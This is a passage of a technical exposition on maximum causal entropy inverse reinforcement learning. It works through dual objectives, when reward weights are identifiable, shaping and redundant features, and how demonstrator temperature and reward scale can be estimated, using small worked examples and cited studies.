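Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why these totals are a natural target. A policy's expected discounted reward is $\theta\cdot F(\pi)$, so any policy that matches the demonstrator's totals achieves the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

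Usually many policies have the same feature totals. In the two-state environment with $\gamma=1/2$, suppose the agent starts in A and the only feature equals 1 in A and 0 in B. The feature total is 2 for an agent that never leaves A and 1 for one that leaves at once and never returns. Suppose the demonstrator's total is 1.8. A policy that stays in A with probability $x$ and returns from B with probability $y$ has this total when $1.8=1+\tfrac12(1.8x+0.2y)$, or $9x+y=8$.

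| Chance of staying in A | Chance of returning from B | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.78 | 1 | 0.95 |

Ziebart and colleagues choose the policy with the most causal entropy:

$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\pi)=F_E.$$

This is the discounted form of their problem. In the example, the solution is the middle row, where the agent moves to A with probability 0.8 from either state.

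They look for a random policy because an optimal one usually can't match the totals. An optimal agent that likes A never leaves it, and one that dislikes A never comes back, so no optimal policy for a nonzero weight has a total of 1.8. For a test, they generated five noisy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering. A method that assumed the demonstrations were optimal performed poorly, because no cost function had an optimal flight with the demonstrated features. Maximum causal entropy recovered a cost function whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost.

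The entropy has to be causal because, as Gleave and Toyer note, maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories favors actions with uncertain outcomes. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) adds that the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories may not factor into a policy and the given transition probabilities, in which case no agent could produce it.

### How the multipliers become a reward

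The problem above does not mention a reward. One appears when the observer attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each feature's constraint and maximizes

$$L(\pi,\theta) = \lambda H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\big(F(\pi)-F_E\big).$$

Multiplying the entropy by $\lambda$ leaves the best policy unchanged and puts the multipliers in the same units as the rewards of an agent with temperature $\lambda$. For a fixed $\theta$, the term $\theta\cdot F_E$ is a constant, and what remains is the objective of a soft-optimal agent with reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The maximizing policy $\pi_\theta$ is therefore soft-optimal, and the maximum is

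$$g(\theta) = J(\theta)-\theta\cdot F_E,$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the expected soft value of the starting state. This function $g$ is the dual objective.

If a policy has the right totals, the second term of $L$ is zero, so $\lambda H(\pi)=L(\pi,\theta)\le g(\theta)$. Every $\theta$ therefore gives an upper limit on the entropy of a matching policy, and the observer looks for the lowest limit. If $\pi_\theta$ itself has the right totals, then $\lambda H(\pi_\theta)=g(\theta)$, so it reaches the limit and solves the original problem.

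Differentiating the soft Bellman equations with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla V(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla Q(s,a),\qquad \nabla Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\nabla V(s').$$

These are ordinary Bellman equations with the features in place of the reward. So $\nabla Q(s,a)$ lists the feature totals that the agent can expect after taking $a$ in $s$, and the gradient of the dual objective is

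$$\nabla g(\theta)=F(\pi_\theta)-F_E.$$

To minimize $g$, the observer solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, computes the feature totals of the resulting policy, and raises the weight of each feature whose total is higher for the demonstrator than for that policy. The observer repeats these steps until the totals agree.

In the example with $\lambda=1$, the agent can reach either state from both A and B, so $V(A)-V(B)=\theta$ and it moves to A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta/2})$. Its total is $1+p$, and the dual objective is

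$$g(\theta)=2\log(1+e^{\theta/2})-0.8\,\theta.$$

At $\theta=0$ the total is 1.5, which is too low, so the weight rises. The total reaches 1.8 at $\theta=2\log4\approx2.77$, where $p=0.8$ and $g(\theta)$ is 1.00, the entropy of the middle row in the table.

This is the same reward difference that the state-only test gave for the full policy, but here the observer knows less than the full policy. All three demonstrators in the table give $\theta=2.77$, including the one who never returns from B, although no reward on A alone would make a soft-optimal agent behave that way. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some weighted sum of the features, the fitted policy is the same as the demonstrator's policy.

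### A unique policy and a convex objective

The fitted policy is unique in every state it visits, but proving this takes some care because, as Gleave and Toyer note, the original problem is not in general convex in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent has to turn right at two junctions to reach a goal. One policy turns right with probability 1 at the first junction and 0.25 at the second, and another reverses these probabilities. Both reach the goal 25 percent of the time. Their average turns right with probability 0.625 at each junction and reaches the goal 39 percent of the time, so it no longer matches the total.

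Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by using the probabilities of whole sequences of actions as variables. Bloem and Bambos (2014) extended the method to an infinite horizon with discounting in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. In a later paper with the same title, Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018) showed that both the discounted problem and one that uses long-run average entropy can be rewritten as convex problems. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) points out that with ordinary entropy, by contrast, finding the best policy is a nonconvex problem even in an MDP.

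One convex form uses the expected discounted visit counts $\eta(s,a)$. The feature totals are linear in $\eta$, as are the conditions that the environment imposes on it. The causal entropy is

$$-\sum_{s,a}\eta(s,a)\log\frac{\eta(s,a)}{\sum_b\eta(s,b)},$$

which is concave. Suppose two policies both solve the problem. Averaging their $\eta$ gives another policy with the right totals, and it would have strictly more entropy if the two policies differed in any state that both visit. They must therefore agree in the starting state, then in every state they can reach from it in one step, and so on.

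The dual objective is convex because it is the maximum, over policies, of functions linear in $\theta$, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. But a convex function can have a flat bottom, where many different weights produce the same fitted policy. Whether this happens depends on the function's curvature.

### The curvature of the dual objective

When $\theta$ changes, both the action probabilities and the expected totals in $\nabla V(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\nabla Q(s,a)$ change. Differentiating again therefore gives two terms:

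$$\nabla^2V(s)=\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[\nabla Q(s,a)\big]+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\pi_\theta(a|s)P(s'|s,a)\,\nabla^2V(s').$$

The second term is the expected curvature at the next state. Replacing it repeatedly by the same formula gives the curvature of $g$ in any direction $u$:

$$u^\top\nabla^2g(\theta)\,u=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)}\big[u\cdot\nabla Q(s_t,a)\big]\Big].$$

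*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the finite-horizon version. The quantity $u\cdot\nabla Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ if the reward were $u\cdot\phi$ alone, with no entropy term. The curvature is large when the agent's choices strongly affect how much $u\cdot\phi$ it collects.

In the example, moving to A rather than B adds 1/2 to the expected total. The variance in each state is $0.8\cdot0.2\cdot(1/2)^2=0.04$, and their discounted sum is 0.08. An observer who measured the total as 1.81 instead of 1.80 would therefore raise the estimate of $\theta$ by about $0.01/0.08$, from 2.77 to 2.90.

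The curvature in direction $u$ is zero exactly when, in every state the agent can reach, $u\cdot\nabla Q(s,a)$ is the same for all actions. Call this common value $w(s)$. The Bellman equation then says that

$$u\cdot\phi(s,a)=w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,w(s')$$

for every reachable state and action, so $u\cdot\phi$ is a potential-shaping term. The converse holds because shaping never makes one action better than another.

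This condition does not depend on $\theta$, because a soft-optimal agent gives every action positive probability whatever its weights, so a direction that is flat at one $\theta$ is flat at every $\theta$. If two different weight vectors both minimize $g$, then $g$ is constant on the line segment between them, its curvature along that segment is zero, and their difference gives a shaping term. Conversely, adding a shaping term changes neither the policy nor $g$, provided some policy can produce the demonstrator's totals. So when finite weights match the totals, they are unique if and only if no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term on the reachable pairs.

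The weights are unique if the curvature matrix at $\theta=0$, where the agent acts uniformly at random, has full rank. An observer can check this before seeing any demonstrations. The matrix can have full rank with at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ features, because a policy has only that many independent action probabilities.

### Redundant features

A shaping combination of features has the same total, $w(s_0)$, under every policy, so matching that total can't determine the combination's weight.

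Suppose the observer uses one indicator for A and another for B. Their sum is always 1, which is a shaping term with $w=2$ in both states. The two totals therefore add up to 2 whatever the agent does, and the data determine only $\theta_A-\theta_B=2.77$. Adding the same number to both weights only adds a constant to the reward, so this ambiguity is harmless in most uses. Dropping the indicator for B removes the ambiguity and gives $\theta_A=2.77$.

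Other redundancies are harder to see. Suppose the features count moves from A to B, stays in B, and moves from B back to A. An agent that starts in A can't leave B without first arriving there, so the three totals obey an accounting identity. The combination with weights $-1/2$, $1/2$ and $1$ is a shaping term with $w(A)=0$ and $w(B)=1$, and its total is zero for every policy. Leaving out any one of the features makes the weights of the other two unique. For the demonstrator who stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, they are:

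| Feature left out | Moving to B | Staying in B | Leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in B | −2.77 | 0 | 2.77 |
| Moving to B | 0 | −2.77 | −2.77 |
| Leaving B | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |

All three rewards fit the demonstrator perfectly, and each is the only one that does so within its own set of features. The first describes an agent that dislikes going to B and likes leaving it, while the second describes an agent that dislikes being in B. econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a page of software documentation, describes the method as recovering a reward only within the features the analyst supplies. Unique weights are informative about the demonstrator's reward only if there is independent reason to believe those features are the right ones.

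An observer who knows a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's full policy faces the same ambiguity. But the derivation of the dual problem relies on the soft Bellman equations, so matching feature totals may not recover the demonstrator's weights.

### Populations and average reward

Adding constraints can make more features redundant. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, study a population so large that each agent responds only to the share of the population in each state. Agents care about their long-run average reward, without discounting. The observer knows the long-run shares and the average of each feature, and looks for the policy with the highest average causal entropy among those that keep the shares constant and match the feature averages.

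Because the shares are fixed, the problem is convex in the long-run frequencies of state-action pairs, and its dual does not involve soft Bellman equations. The dual objective is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over all pairs, minus a linear term. Its variables are the feature weights and two multipliers for each state, one for the balance between agents entering and leaving and one for the share. Adding the same constant to all the multipliers of either kind does not change the objective, so Alkır and colleagues first remove these two constants. They then prove that the objective is strongly convex on any bounded set if the features, the transition probabilities and the state indicators together vary in enough independent ways across state-action pairs.

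Fixing the shares has the same effect as adding an indicator for every state to the list of features. A feature that depends only on the state therefore has the same average under every policy that satisfies the constraints. Its weight is never unique, because the observer can raise it and cancel the change with the multipliers for the shares. In the two-state environment, fixing the shares would make the weight on the indicator for A arbitrary instead of unique. More generally, the feature weights are unique only if no nonzero combination of features is the sum of a function of the current state and the expected value of a function of the next state. These two functions can be unrelated, whereas shaping uses the same function in both places.

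Alkır and colleagues tested their methods on models of malware spread and consumer choice. The recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators', but policies can match closely even when the reward weights aren't unique.

### Totals at the edge of what is possible

Even without redundant features, finite weights may not exist. The expected feature totals that policies can achieve form a convex region with deterministic policies at its corners. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, so its totals always lie strictly inside this region. Every interior point corresponds to some finite weights.

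In the example, a soft-optimal agent's total is $1+p$, which lies strictly between 1 and 2. If the demonstrator never leaves A, the total is 2 and the dual objective becomes

$$g(\theta)=2\log(1+e^{-\theta/2}).$$

This falls toward zero as $\theta$ increases without reaching it, so gradient descent raises $\theta$ indefinitely. The original problem still has a solution, a policy that always stays in A and has zero entropy. Ziebart and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the fitted distribution gives every action positive probability. An observer who assumed an optimal demonstrator would conclude only that $\theta$ is positive.

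Ziebart and colleagues also assume that some policy can produce the demonstrator's totals, but errors in the data can violate this assumption. Suppose the observer uses indicators for both states but stops recording after ten steps. The two totals then add up to 1.998 instead of 2. Lowering both weights by $c$ leaves the policy unchanged and reduces $g$ by about $0.002c$, so the objective has no minimum and the weights drift toward minus infinity. Using the same horizon for the demonstrations and the model prevents this.

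### What a penalty on the weights selects

A common remedy is to add a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the dual objective, where $\rho$ is a small positive number. The penalized objective always has exactly one minimum, at which

$$F_E-F(\pi_\theta)=\rho\,\theta.$$

The fitted policy now misses each total by an amount proportional to the feature's weight. Ziebart and colleagues suggest either regularizing the weights or allowing small deviations from the totals. The two are closely related. For example, allowing each total to be off by up to $\varepsilon$ adds the penalty $\varepsilon\sum_j|\theta_j|$ to the dual objective.

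For the demonstrator who never leaves A, the penalty gives $\theta=2.4$ when $\rho=0.1$, 5.6 when $\rho=0.01$ and 9.3 when $\rho=0.001$. The data show that the weight is large, but the penalty determines the estimate. When the total is 1.8, the penalty matters much less. Setting $\rho=0.01$ lowers the estimate from 2.77 to 2.48, and this error disappears as $\rho$ approaches 0.

If the weights are not unique, a very small penalty selects the shortest weight vector that fits. With indicators for both states, the weights are 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. With a separate indicator for each state-action pair, they are 0.83 for staying in A, −0.28 for leaving A, −0.83 for staying in B and 0.28 for leaving B. This second reward depends on the action, even if the demonstrator cares only about being in A. The result also depends on units, because multiplying a feature by ten reduces the penalty for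 giving it a large effect on the reward.

### The dual objective and the likelihood of finite data

An observer could instead choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. For a soft-optimal agent, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a|s)=V(s)-Q(s,a)$. Substituting the soft Bellman equation and adding up along a recorded trajectory gives

$$-\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)=V(s_0)-\sum_t\gamma^t\,\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,|\,s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

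The left side is $\lambda$ times a negative log-likelihood in which later choices count for less. Gleave and Toyer call the corresponding product of powers the discounted likelihood. The first two terms on the right average to the dual objective. The last sum measures how much better or worse the actual next states were than the agent could have expected.

Luck averages to zero over all trajectories the demonstrator could produce, so with unlimited data the two methods choose the same weights. The expected loss then depends on the demonstrator only through the feature totals. In the example, all three demonstrators with a total of 1.8 give the fitted policy an expected loss of 1.00. This is why the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest possible worst-case log-loss among predictors that know only the totals and the environment, as Ziebart and colleagues proved. Maximum likelihood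 also works for rewards that are not linear in their parameters, such as neural networks, but Gleave and Toyer note that the entropy justification does not apply to them.

With deterministic transitions there is no luck, so the two methods also agree on finite data. With random transitions, the luck in a finite record generally doesn't cancel, and it depends on $\theta$ through $V$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example with two decisions, no discounting and $\lambda=1$. At the first decision, the agent is in state $x$ and chooses between action $a$, which leads to $y$, and action $b$, which leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. At the second decision, $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in $x$ or $\theta_y$ in $y$, and $b$ earns nothing. In the only record, the agent takes $b$, lands in $y$ and takes $a$.

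The record's feature totals are 0 for taking $a$ in $x$ and 1 for taking $a$ in $y$. The only policy with these totals takes $a$ at the first decision, which leads to $y$ for certain. Matching the totals therefore fits a policy that starts with $a$, although the agent started with $b$, because a chance arrival in $y$ is counted as evidence of a preference for $y$. Under maximum likelihood, the choice of $b$ is evidence that $x$ is more valuable than $y$, since only $b$ can lead to $x$.

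The likelihood has a different drawback, which is that the negative log-likelihood can be non-convex when transitions are random. For the same record, it is 1.29 at $(\theta_x,\theta_y)=(2,4)$ and 1.48 at $(-4,2)$, but 1.64 at the midpoint $(-1,3)$, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Gradient descent may therefore stop at weights that are not the best fit. The dual objective is convex for any record. Whether an efficient algorithm can maximize the likelihood under random transitions is an open question.

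## Temperature and the scale of the reward

Every formula so far for recovering a reward multiplies logarithms of action probabilities by the temperature $\lambda$, which the observer must know in advance because it can't be inferred from behavior. If $\lambda$ is unknown, the policy determines only the ratio $r/\lambda$, up to shaping.

To see this, multiply both the reward and the temperature by some $c>0$. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, this multiplies every optimal action value by $c$, and the choice probabilities stay the same because they depend only on $Q^*/\lambda$. For a soft-optimal agent, multiply the soft Bellman equations by $c$:

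$$cQ(s,a) = c\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,cV(s'), \qquad cV(s) = c\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{cQ(s,a)}{c\lambda}\Big).$$

Multiplying the soft Bellman equations for reward $r$ and temperature $\lambda$ by $c > 0$ shows that $cQ$ and $cV$ satisfy the soft Bellman equations for reward $cr$ and temperature $c\lambda$. Those equations have only one solution, so the new values are $cQ$ and $cV$. The new policy is $\exp((cQ-cV)/(c\lambda)) = \exp((Q-V)/\lambda)$, which is the same as before.

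Conversely, dividing the recovery formula by $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{\lambda} = \log\pi(a|s)+u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,u(s'), \qquad u=v/\lambda.$$

The policy fixes everything here except $u$, and it is compatible with any $\lambda$. An unknown temperature therefore adds one free parameter to the $|S|$ that shaping leaves. The economists' version of the model has the same limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the scale of the unobserved shocks is unknown, choices identify only the reward divided by that scale.

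In the two-state example, a soft-optimal agent with a state-only reward moves to A with probability 0.8 from either state. The reward is 2.77 higher in A than in B if $\lambda=1$, and 5.55 higher if $\lambda=2$. Watching the agent for longer doesn't reveal which is correct, and neither does watching it in other environments, because the argument above works for any transition probabilities and discount factor. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant when $\lambda$ is known. If $\lambda$ is unknown but the same in both, the scale is also undetermined.

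### When the scale matters

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies. It also doesn't change predictions about the same agent in a new environment, if the observer scales $\lambda$ with the reward and the agent is as noisy there as before. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a practical example. It infers values from language models' actions and measures a gap between beliefs and actions before and after the models reason. The size of the inferred values depended on the assumed temperature, but the gap shrank after reasoning at every temperature tested.

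The scale matters when someone adds the inferred reward to a quantity in other units. Suppose a planner could keep the agent in A rather than B for a penalty of 4 per step. This is worthwhile if A is worth 5.55 more than B, but not if it is worth 2.77 more.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) contains a problem that shows the same distinction. A system recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. One conference has 80 percent application papers and 20 percent theory papers, and another has 20 percent application papers and 80 percent benchmark papers. To pick the better one, the system needs only the relative sizes of the gaps in relevance between the three kinds of paper, not their scale. But if professors charge for their opinions, the system also has to decide whether a better recommendation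 is worth the fee, which depends on the scale. If it assumed twice the true temperature, it would overestimate the benefit of good advice by a factor of two and might pay for too much of it.

Comparisons between people have the same problem. If one person moves to A 80 percent of the time and another 90 percent, the inferred reward gaps are $2.77\lambda_1$ and $4.39\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are their temperatures. The second person moves to A more often but has the smaller reward gap if their temperature is below 0.63 times the first person's.

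An analyst who combines data from several sources needs to know at least their relative temperatures. Suppose one source covers some choices and a noisier source covers others. If the analyst assumes the same temperature for both, they will underestimate the reward differences in the noisier source relative to those in the other source, which can change which option looks best.

### Demonstrators with different temperatures

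Relative temperatures, unlike absolute ones, can be learned from behavior. Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators have the same reward, dynamics and discount factor but different temperatures, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The recovery formula holds for both, and subtracting one version from the other gives

$$\lambda_1\log\pi_1(a|s)-\lambda_2\log\pi_2(a|s) = w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,w(s'), \qquad w=v_2-v_1.$$

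So the left side must be a shaping term. Suppose another pair of temperatures $(\lambda_1',\lambda_2')$, with a different ratio, also made it one. Multiply the first relation by $\lambda_2'$ and the second by $\lambda_2$, and subtract. The $\log\pi_2$ terms cancel, leaving

$$(\lambda_1\lambda_2'-\lambda_1'\lambda_2)\log\pi_1(a|s) = \text{a shaping term}.$$

The number in parentheses is nonzero because the ratios differ, so $\log\pi_1$ is a shaping term. The reward is $\lambda_1\log\pi_1$ plus shaping, so it is a shaped version of the zero reward. In that case both demonstrators choose uniformly at random, and their behavior contains no information about their temperatures. For every other reward, the two policies determine $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$.

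Additional demonstrators with different temperatures provide no further information about the reward, since shaping preserves the policy at every temperature and the common scale is still free. With $K$ demonstrators, the observer learns $K-1$ temperature ratios, and $|S|+1$ numbers remain undetermined.

The soft-optimal agent in the earlier example earns 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=1/2$. We now add a second agent with the same reward but twice the temperature.

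| | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of switching in state 1 | 0.586 | 0.537 | |
| Chance of staying in state 2 | 0.794 | 0.657 | |
| Log-odds of switching in state 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.33 |
| Log-odds of staying in state 2 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 2.08 |
| Staying twice in state 2 compared with leaving and coming back | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2 |

The log-odds give a wrong ratio that differs between states, because the noisier agent plans for more noise in its later choices and so values state 2 less. The last row avoids this by comparing discounted sums of log-probabilities along two paths with the same start, end and length. Multiplying the difference between the sums by each agent's $\lambda$ gives a difference in discounted reward of 1.5 for both agents.

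With Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, the observer can use the log-odds directly. These agents plan with $Q^*$, which doesn't depend on temperature, so if two of them share a reward, one agent's log-odds are the same multiple of the other's in every state. If the multiple varies between states, either the agents don't share a reward or the model is wrong.

Transport researchers estimate a ratio of temperatures when they combine data on real trips with answers to hypothetical questions. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) uses the same preferences for both but gives the survey answers their own scale $\mu$, which corresponds to the temperature of the real choices divided by that of the answers. A value below 1 would mean that people answer less consistently than they travel. The relative scale matters especially in this study because e-scooters and shared electric bikes appear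 only in the survey.

Other methods choose the temperatures beforehand. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a baseline that sets each demonstrator's temperature from a declared level of suboptimality and then fits only the reward. One of those temperatures can set the reward's units, but the others are empirical assumptions that the demonstrations could contradict.

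### Demonstrators who are also biased

The temperature ratio is no longer identifiable if demonstrators can have different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) models demonstrator $i$ as having a temperature $\lambda_i$ and a bias $\epsilon_i$, so that it acts on the reward $(\theta+\epsilon_i)\cdot\phi$ instead of the true reward $\theta\cdot\phi$. Its policy depends only on $(\theta+\epsilon_i)/\lambda_i$, so for any choice of $\theta$ and the temperatures, some set of biases fits the data equally well. For example, a demonstrator who chooses option A less consistently than others may be noisier or may like A less.

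Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true $\theta$ is not the only best fit and don't guarantee that their method finds it. They point out that the method could fit the data with $\theta=0$ and a separate reward for each demonstrator. In their neural-network version, they discourage this by penalizing large biases.

They tested the method on a grid under 121 combinations of noise and bias, repeating each combination 100 times. Each test used 40 trajectories from each of five simulated demonstrators. The recovered policies performed 30.3 percent better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all the demonstrations as coming from one agent. The advantage was especially large when demonstrators were consistent but biased, which suggests that estimating the biases mattered at least as much as estimating the temperatures.

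The simulated biases were independent and averaged zero, so the reward the demonstrators had in common was close to the true one. If they had all shared a bias, the method could not have distinguished it from part of $\theta$. On two Atari games, using demonstrations from both a trained program and humans, the method scored 17 percent higher than one that ignored who had produced each demonstration. This is evidence of better imitation, but Beliaev and Pedarsani did not check the recovered rewards outside the grid.

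### A temperature that varies by state

A demonstrator may also be noisier in some states than in others, perhaps because the decisions there are harder. If the observer knows how the temperature varies, the recovery formula still works with $\lambda(s)$ in place of $\lambda$:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda(s)\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

If the temperature varies by state and the observer doesn't know its values, each state has a free number $\lambda(s)$ as well as $v(s)$. This is much worse than an unknown common temperature, because changing the temperatures separately changes the relative sizes of reward differences in different states, which can change the ranking of policies.

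The Boltzmann-rational agent in the example switches out of state 1 with log-odds of 0.5 and stays in state 2 with log-odds of 1.5. With $\lambda=1$ in both states, these are also the gaps between its action values. If $\lambda$ were instead 3 in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2, the gaps would be 1.5 and 0.5. Those gaps fit the reward that wrongly ranked "always switch" above "always stay" in the earlier comparison of policies.

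With two actions per state, an observer of such an agent learns no more than an observer of an optimal agent that reveals ties. The probabilities show which action is better, but not by how much, because the temperature is unknown. With three or more actions, the observer also learns the relative sizes of the gaps within each state, but still can't compare gaps across states.

Assumptions about the reward can restore the missing comparisons. The nested logit model of economics divides options into groups, such as public and private transport, and gives each group its own noise scale. Options in different groups share the same preference weights, for example on time and cost, which makes the relative scales identifiable. *Nested logit* (2026) explains that the analyst has to fix exactly one scale, however many levels of grouping there are. However, the scale of a group with only one option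 can't be estimated, because it cancels out of the choice probabilities.

### One known reward difference

To fix the scale, an observer needs information from outside the demonstrations. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) lists several options for the same problem in a model with a penalty for attention: fixing one coefficient of the utility function, measuring utility in known units of money, setting $\lambda$ by convention, or using other evidence about the scale.

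A single known reward difference is enough to determine $\lambda$ if shaping can't change that difference. The commuter picks coffee three times as often as tea, so the reward for coffee is $\lambda\log3$ higher. If the commuter chooses evenly once coffee costs a dollar more, then coffee must be worth one dollar more at equal prices, so $\lambda=1/\log3\approx0.91$ dollars. The observer can then express in dollars all the commuter's other reward differences that shaping can't change.

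We could determine $\lambda$ in the two-state example if we knew that staying twice in state 2 gives 1.5 more reward than leaving and coming back. Knowing only that staying in state 2 gives 1 more reward than staying in state 1 would not be enough, because for every $\lambda$ some potential produces this difference.

Economists use the money method routinely. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes how an analyst can set the coefficient on cost to −1 and estimate the scale, which turns the other coefficients into amounts of money. This assumes that a dollar counts equally in every choice. It makes people comparable in dollars, but a dollar may matter more to one person than to another. The paper also warns that people may respond differently to cost for reasons other than noise. Someone who hardly reacts to prices may choose carelessly or may care little about money.

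### Calibration on a task with a known reward

The observer can also estimate $\lambda$ from the demonstrator's behavior on a task whose reward is already known, then use this estimate when the demonstrator pursues their own goals. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), using 10-by-10 grids with tiles of four colors, where the reward depended on the color. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, choices between two trajectories, and decisions about when to stop a robot.

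For each type, they collected five responses under each of four known rewards and chose the temperature that made these responses most likely. The average error in $1/\lambda$ was between 0.05 and 0.06. They then collected five more responses under an unknown reward and used them to infer that reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted temperature led to much better policies than assuming $\lambda=1$, with results close to those from the true temperature.

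All the candidate reward vectors here had the same length, so the inference couldn't compensate for a wrong $\lambda$ by rescaling the reward, and the error changed the relative values of the colors. Assuming too little noise was worse than assuming too much. If a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as $1/\lambda$ rises, so an observer who expects almost no mistakes will reject the true reward. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains a best fit at any assumed temperature. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. With little data, its method worked best when it assumed a somewhat noisier demonstrator than the real one.

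Calibration depends on the temperature staying the same between tasks. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated people with systematic biases. For people who cared too little about the future, the fitted temperature was nearly the same for every reward. For people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances, it varied more between rewards, and using the fitted value was no better than assuming $\lambda=1$.

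They also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To infer each reward, they fitted the temperature to the data from the other four. This improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations, which they had made difficult by making the controls slip. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The same person can thus have a different temperature for each kind of feedback, so a temperature measured on one kind may not apply to another.

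The people in the study were pursuing assigned rewards throughout. To infer a person's own goals, the observer also has to assume that the assigned reward in the calibration task motivates them as much as intended. If it motivates them only half as much, the estimated temperature and the scale of the reward inferred from their later choices will both be twice as high as they should be. Ghosal and colleagues say that how to obtain the temperature in practice is an open question.

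### Norms and priors

An observer can also settle the scale by assuming the overall size of the reward. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, do this for zero-sum games between two soft-optimal players. The payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$. Taking logarithms of the players' action probabilities gives linear equations

$$X\theta = \lambda y,$$

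where $y$ contains the log-odds and $X$ contains expected feature differences between actions. Least squares gives an estimate of $\theta/\lambda$. If the true $\theta$ has length 1, then the length of this estimate is $1/\lambda$, which gives both unknowns. The solution is unique exactly when the columns of $X$ are linearly independent and at least one player does not choose uniformly.

They simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and a true temperature of 2, using 10,000 observations in each of 50 trials.

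| Temperature used | Average error in $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the assumed length | 0.12 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.04 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The true $\theta$ has length 1, so assuming a temperature of 1, which halves the estimate, gives an error of 0.5, and assuming 4, which doubles it, gives an error of 1. The estimated temperature does about as well as the true one because the method is given the correct length of $\theta$. When Virk and colleagues gave it a wrong length, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, although the relative weights of the features were still accurate. Someone therefore has to supply either the length or the temperature.

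A length also depends on the units of the features and, in a decision process, on the choice of potential. For the Boltzmann-rational agent in the example, the observer could remove the dependence on the potential by normalizing the advantages, which shaping doesn't change. At the true temperature of 1, the four advantages are 0, −0.5, −1.5 and 0, and they form a vector of length 1.58. Setting its length to 1 would give a temperature of $\lambda=0.63$.

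Bayesian methods can use a prior over rewards and temperatures instead of fixing the reward's length. The pairs $(r,\lambda)$ and $(cr,c\lambda)$ give the data the same probability, so their relative plausibility depends only on the prior. More data sharpens the estimate of $r/\lambda$ but doesn't change the uncertainty about the scale for a given ratio.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, inferred the temperature and the reward weights from simulated people steering a robot through zones with different rules. They considered six temperatures between 0.01 and 10 and restricted the reward weights to nonnegative vectors that sum to 1. In 300 runs with 20 demonstrations each, joint inference estimated the temperature more accurately than a method that assumed the wrong weights, and the weights more accurately than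 one that assumed the wrong temperature. The wrong temperatures came from a different level of expertise, so that comparison shows the effect of a large error.

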